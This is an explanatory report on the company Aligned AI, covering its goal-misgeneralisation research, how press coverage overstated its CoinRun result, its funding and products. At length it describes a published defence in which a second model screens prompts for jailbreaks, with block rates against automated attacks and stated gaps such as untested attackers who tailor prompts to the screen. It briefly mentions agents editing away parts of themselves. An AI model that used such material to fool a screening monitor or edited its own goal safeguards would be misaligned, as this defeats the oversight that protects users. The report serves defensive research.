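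Armstrong answered that an AI that knows how fragile human values are will behave much more cautiously. The questioner then asked what it would do, since it may damage other values if it acts on the ones it knows, and may wait forever if it tries to learn them all first. They also asked whether the AI was supposed to be able to list every value people might hold. This objection applies to the conservative methods Armstrong had proposed, because they protect only the interpretations of a goal that the AI has thought of.

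Another questioner worried that people form some of their values under scarcity or abuse, and that an AI might entrench those values. Armstrong replied that a value may be worth keeping even if it developed in a bad system. In societies with little trust, for example, trade depends on hospitality, but people come to value hospitality for its own sake.

### How did the company present the CoinRun result?

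The company's public claims became much bolder in 2023. In August, Lev-Ram reported in *Fortune* that Gorman's team was building "an alternative to OpenAI", a model that would learn concepts corresponding to human ones. Gorman told her that the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle.

On 28 September, Armstrong and colleagues released their CoinRun paper, and *Fortune* published an article about it the same day. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) reported that the new algorithm could make self-driving cars and robots far more reliable if it held up in real-world testing. He illustrated the problem with a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road. By his account, Uber's training data had shown pedestrians only on crossings, so the software had learned to identify crossings instead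 of people.

Gorman suggested to Kahn that a robot could learn in a simulator to pick up one cup, then handle cups of other shapes in other lighting, or that it could work safely beside people without a cage. Gorman also suggested that the algorithm might help to moderate social media. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE had made good progress with only half of its 50 example levels. The company's goal was a system that would find the right objective the first time it encountered something unfamiliar, which Kahn pointed out would have been necessary to save the woman in Arizona.

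In Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries" and described the benchmark as the key to cars that could drive from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen. The release doesn't give the agent's score, which was about 72% of the coins in one simple video game.

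Kahn describes ACE as testing its two hypotheses against the new data by itself, and the company claimed that the agent works out what to do "just as a human would". Neither account mentions that a person told the agent which goal was right, though about half of the improvement depended on that choice. A self-driving car that meets a pedestrian in an unexpected place has no time to ask a person which goal is right.

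Kahn quotes no outside experts. The press release quotes John Sviokla, a co-founder of the advisory firm GAI Insights, who called the research "a critical step forward" but didn't say he had tested it.

Armstrong was more measured when he addressed other alignment researchers. In his forum announcement, *alignment can improve generalisation*, he called solving goal misgeneralisation a huge step towards alignment, and thought that methods that work on small problems would plausibly extend to more dangerous environments. He also listed skills that agents would still have to learn, such as not editing away the parts of themselves that generalise their goals.

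Aligned AI also advertised improved capabilities as a benefit of the algorithm, arguing that an AI which is easier to control is also more powerful. This is in tension with the founders' condition that their products shouldn't advance capabilities disproportionately, but doesn't clearly break it, because a robot that understands its task better may be both safer and more useful. The condition would be hard to apply, since nearly any improvement in reliability also makes an AI system worth using in more places.

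### Money and other products

Shortly before the CoinRun announcement, the company raised $730,000 from angel investors. Kahn reported that the investment valued the company at $24 million, which would make the investors' stake about 3%. The rest of its funding came from the founders' own efforts, according to *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an undated interview by EnSpire Oxford, the University of Oxford's entrepreneurship centre.

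The interview lists three methods that had become patents, products or other intellectual property: ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI. EquitAI constrains a language model to produce text without gender bias, and a companion algorithm, faAIr, measures and ranks the gender bias of different models. In September 2023, EquitAI and faAIr won a CogX prize for innovation in reducing algorithmic bias. Readers of the founding announcement had recommended entering this market. Lev-Ram, Kahn, the press release and the interview name no customer for any of the company's products, so there is little evidence of how widely its methods had spread through sales.

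### A second model that screens prompts

The company also worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce material its developer has tried to block. In 2022, Gorman and Armstrong proposed having a second language model inspect each prompt before the chatbot received it. Aligned AI claims to have released the first open-source program of this kind that year. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues developed the idea and tested it against an automated attack that makes many attempts at each request. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

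The screening works as follows:

1. The second model, called the evaluation agent, receives the user's prompt with an instruction to judge it. It must decide whether the prompt could be dangerous to answer or could be an attempt to trick the chatbot.
2. It explains its reasoning and ends with "yes" or "no".
3. The program repeats this several times, because the model doesn't always give the same answer. It adds 2 points for each "yes" and subtracts 1 for each "no".
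4. If the total is positive, the user gets an error message. If it is negative, the prompt goes to the chatbot.

With $N$ evaluations, of which $y$ are "yes", the program blocks a prompt when

$$2y - (N - y) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad y > N/3.$$

A prompt can therefore be blocked even when most evaluations would allow it. Repeating the evaluation also makes the verdict more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent answers "yes" half the time for a dangerous prompt and a tenth of the time for a harmless one. If the answers are independent, 25 evaluations will block the dangerous prompt about 95% of the time and the harmless one about once in 2,000 times.

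Armstrong and colleagues tried two models as the evaluation agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, evaluated each prompt 5 times. Llama 3 8B, which is much smaller and less consistent, evaluated each prompt 25 times, although about 12 evaluations seemed to be enough.

| Prompts | Number | Blocked by Claude | Blocked by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks published by the researchers who devised the method | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
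| Successful attacks from a replication | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Failed attacks from the replication | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Disguised harmful requests, not sorted by success | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Harmful requests in plain language | 159 | 100% | 98.74% |
| Normal requests | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

All 1,000 replicated attacks had succeeded against Llama as the chatbot, but the same model flagged 998 of them as dangerous when it acted as the evaluation agent. Armstrong and colleagues explain that an attacker now has to meet two conflicting requirements, writing a prompt that the chatbot can interpret well enough to answer but that the evaluation agent can't identify as dangerous.

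Armstrong and colleagues estimate that screening makes this kind of attack about 500 times harder. In the replication, roughly one attempt in 30 succeeded without screening. If the agent stops 99.8% of those, about one attempt in 15,000 would still succeed. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts, so a provider would also need to act against users who keep triggering the agent. The attacks they tested were designed to defeat a chatbot alone. They didn't test attackers who knew about the screening and tailored their prompts to it.

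The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Llama blocked one of the 250 normal requests, a question about meeting women. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would block 4,000 of them, and with so few test prompts the true rate could be slightly above 2%. The evaluation did not separately test innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

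Checking the chatbot's answers instead of the prompts worked less well, blocking only 760 of 1,000. But it caught all three successful attacks that had slipped past one of the two prompt evaluators, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest using both checks. They released the program as open source and recommend that regulators consider including similar defences in standards for AI systems. According to EnSpire Oxford, Gorman has also written papers and articles on how companies and policymakers can make AI safer.

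### Is prompt screening concept extrapolation?

In explaining its CoinRun work, Aligned AI treats jailbreaks as evidence of misgeneralisation, presumably because a chatbot that has learned to refuse a request in its usual form may not refuse it in an unusual one. On this view, the chatbot hasn't extended its concept of a forbidden request far enough.

The screening program relies on whatever concept of danger the language model acquired in ordinary training, and combines the model's repeated judgements. It doesn't extend that concept by Armstrong's method, since it doesn't look for rival readings of "dangerous", compare them on unlabelled examples or ask a person to choose between them. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* doesn't mention concept extrapolation. Armstrong and colleagues instead compare their program to work on AI control, in which researchers use smaller, trusted models to monitor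 more powerful, untrusted ones.

It is best seen as a separate product. Its success is even slight evidence against needing a special algorithm here, because an ordinary model already recognised danger in requests that had fooled it in another role. The reader who feared that commercial work would distract the founders therefore had a point, though they didn't abandon their original research. The company partly funded the 2025 paper that tested ACE on faked measurements, a problem much closer to the one the company was founded to solve.

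### What is known about the company now?

In May 2024, Companies House listed Aligned AI as active, and its latest accounts ran to the end of 2022. The last firm evidence of its work dates from 2025, when it produced the prompt-screening paper, the ACE paper and the AI Chaperones framework for chatbots. The prompt-screening paper has four authors, of whom only Armstrong and Gorman gave the company as their affiliation. There is little public evidence about its staff, finances and sales after 2023, and it does not show whether the company was still trading in 2026.
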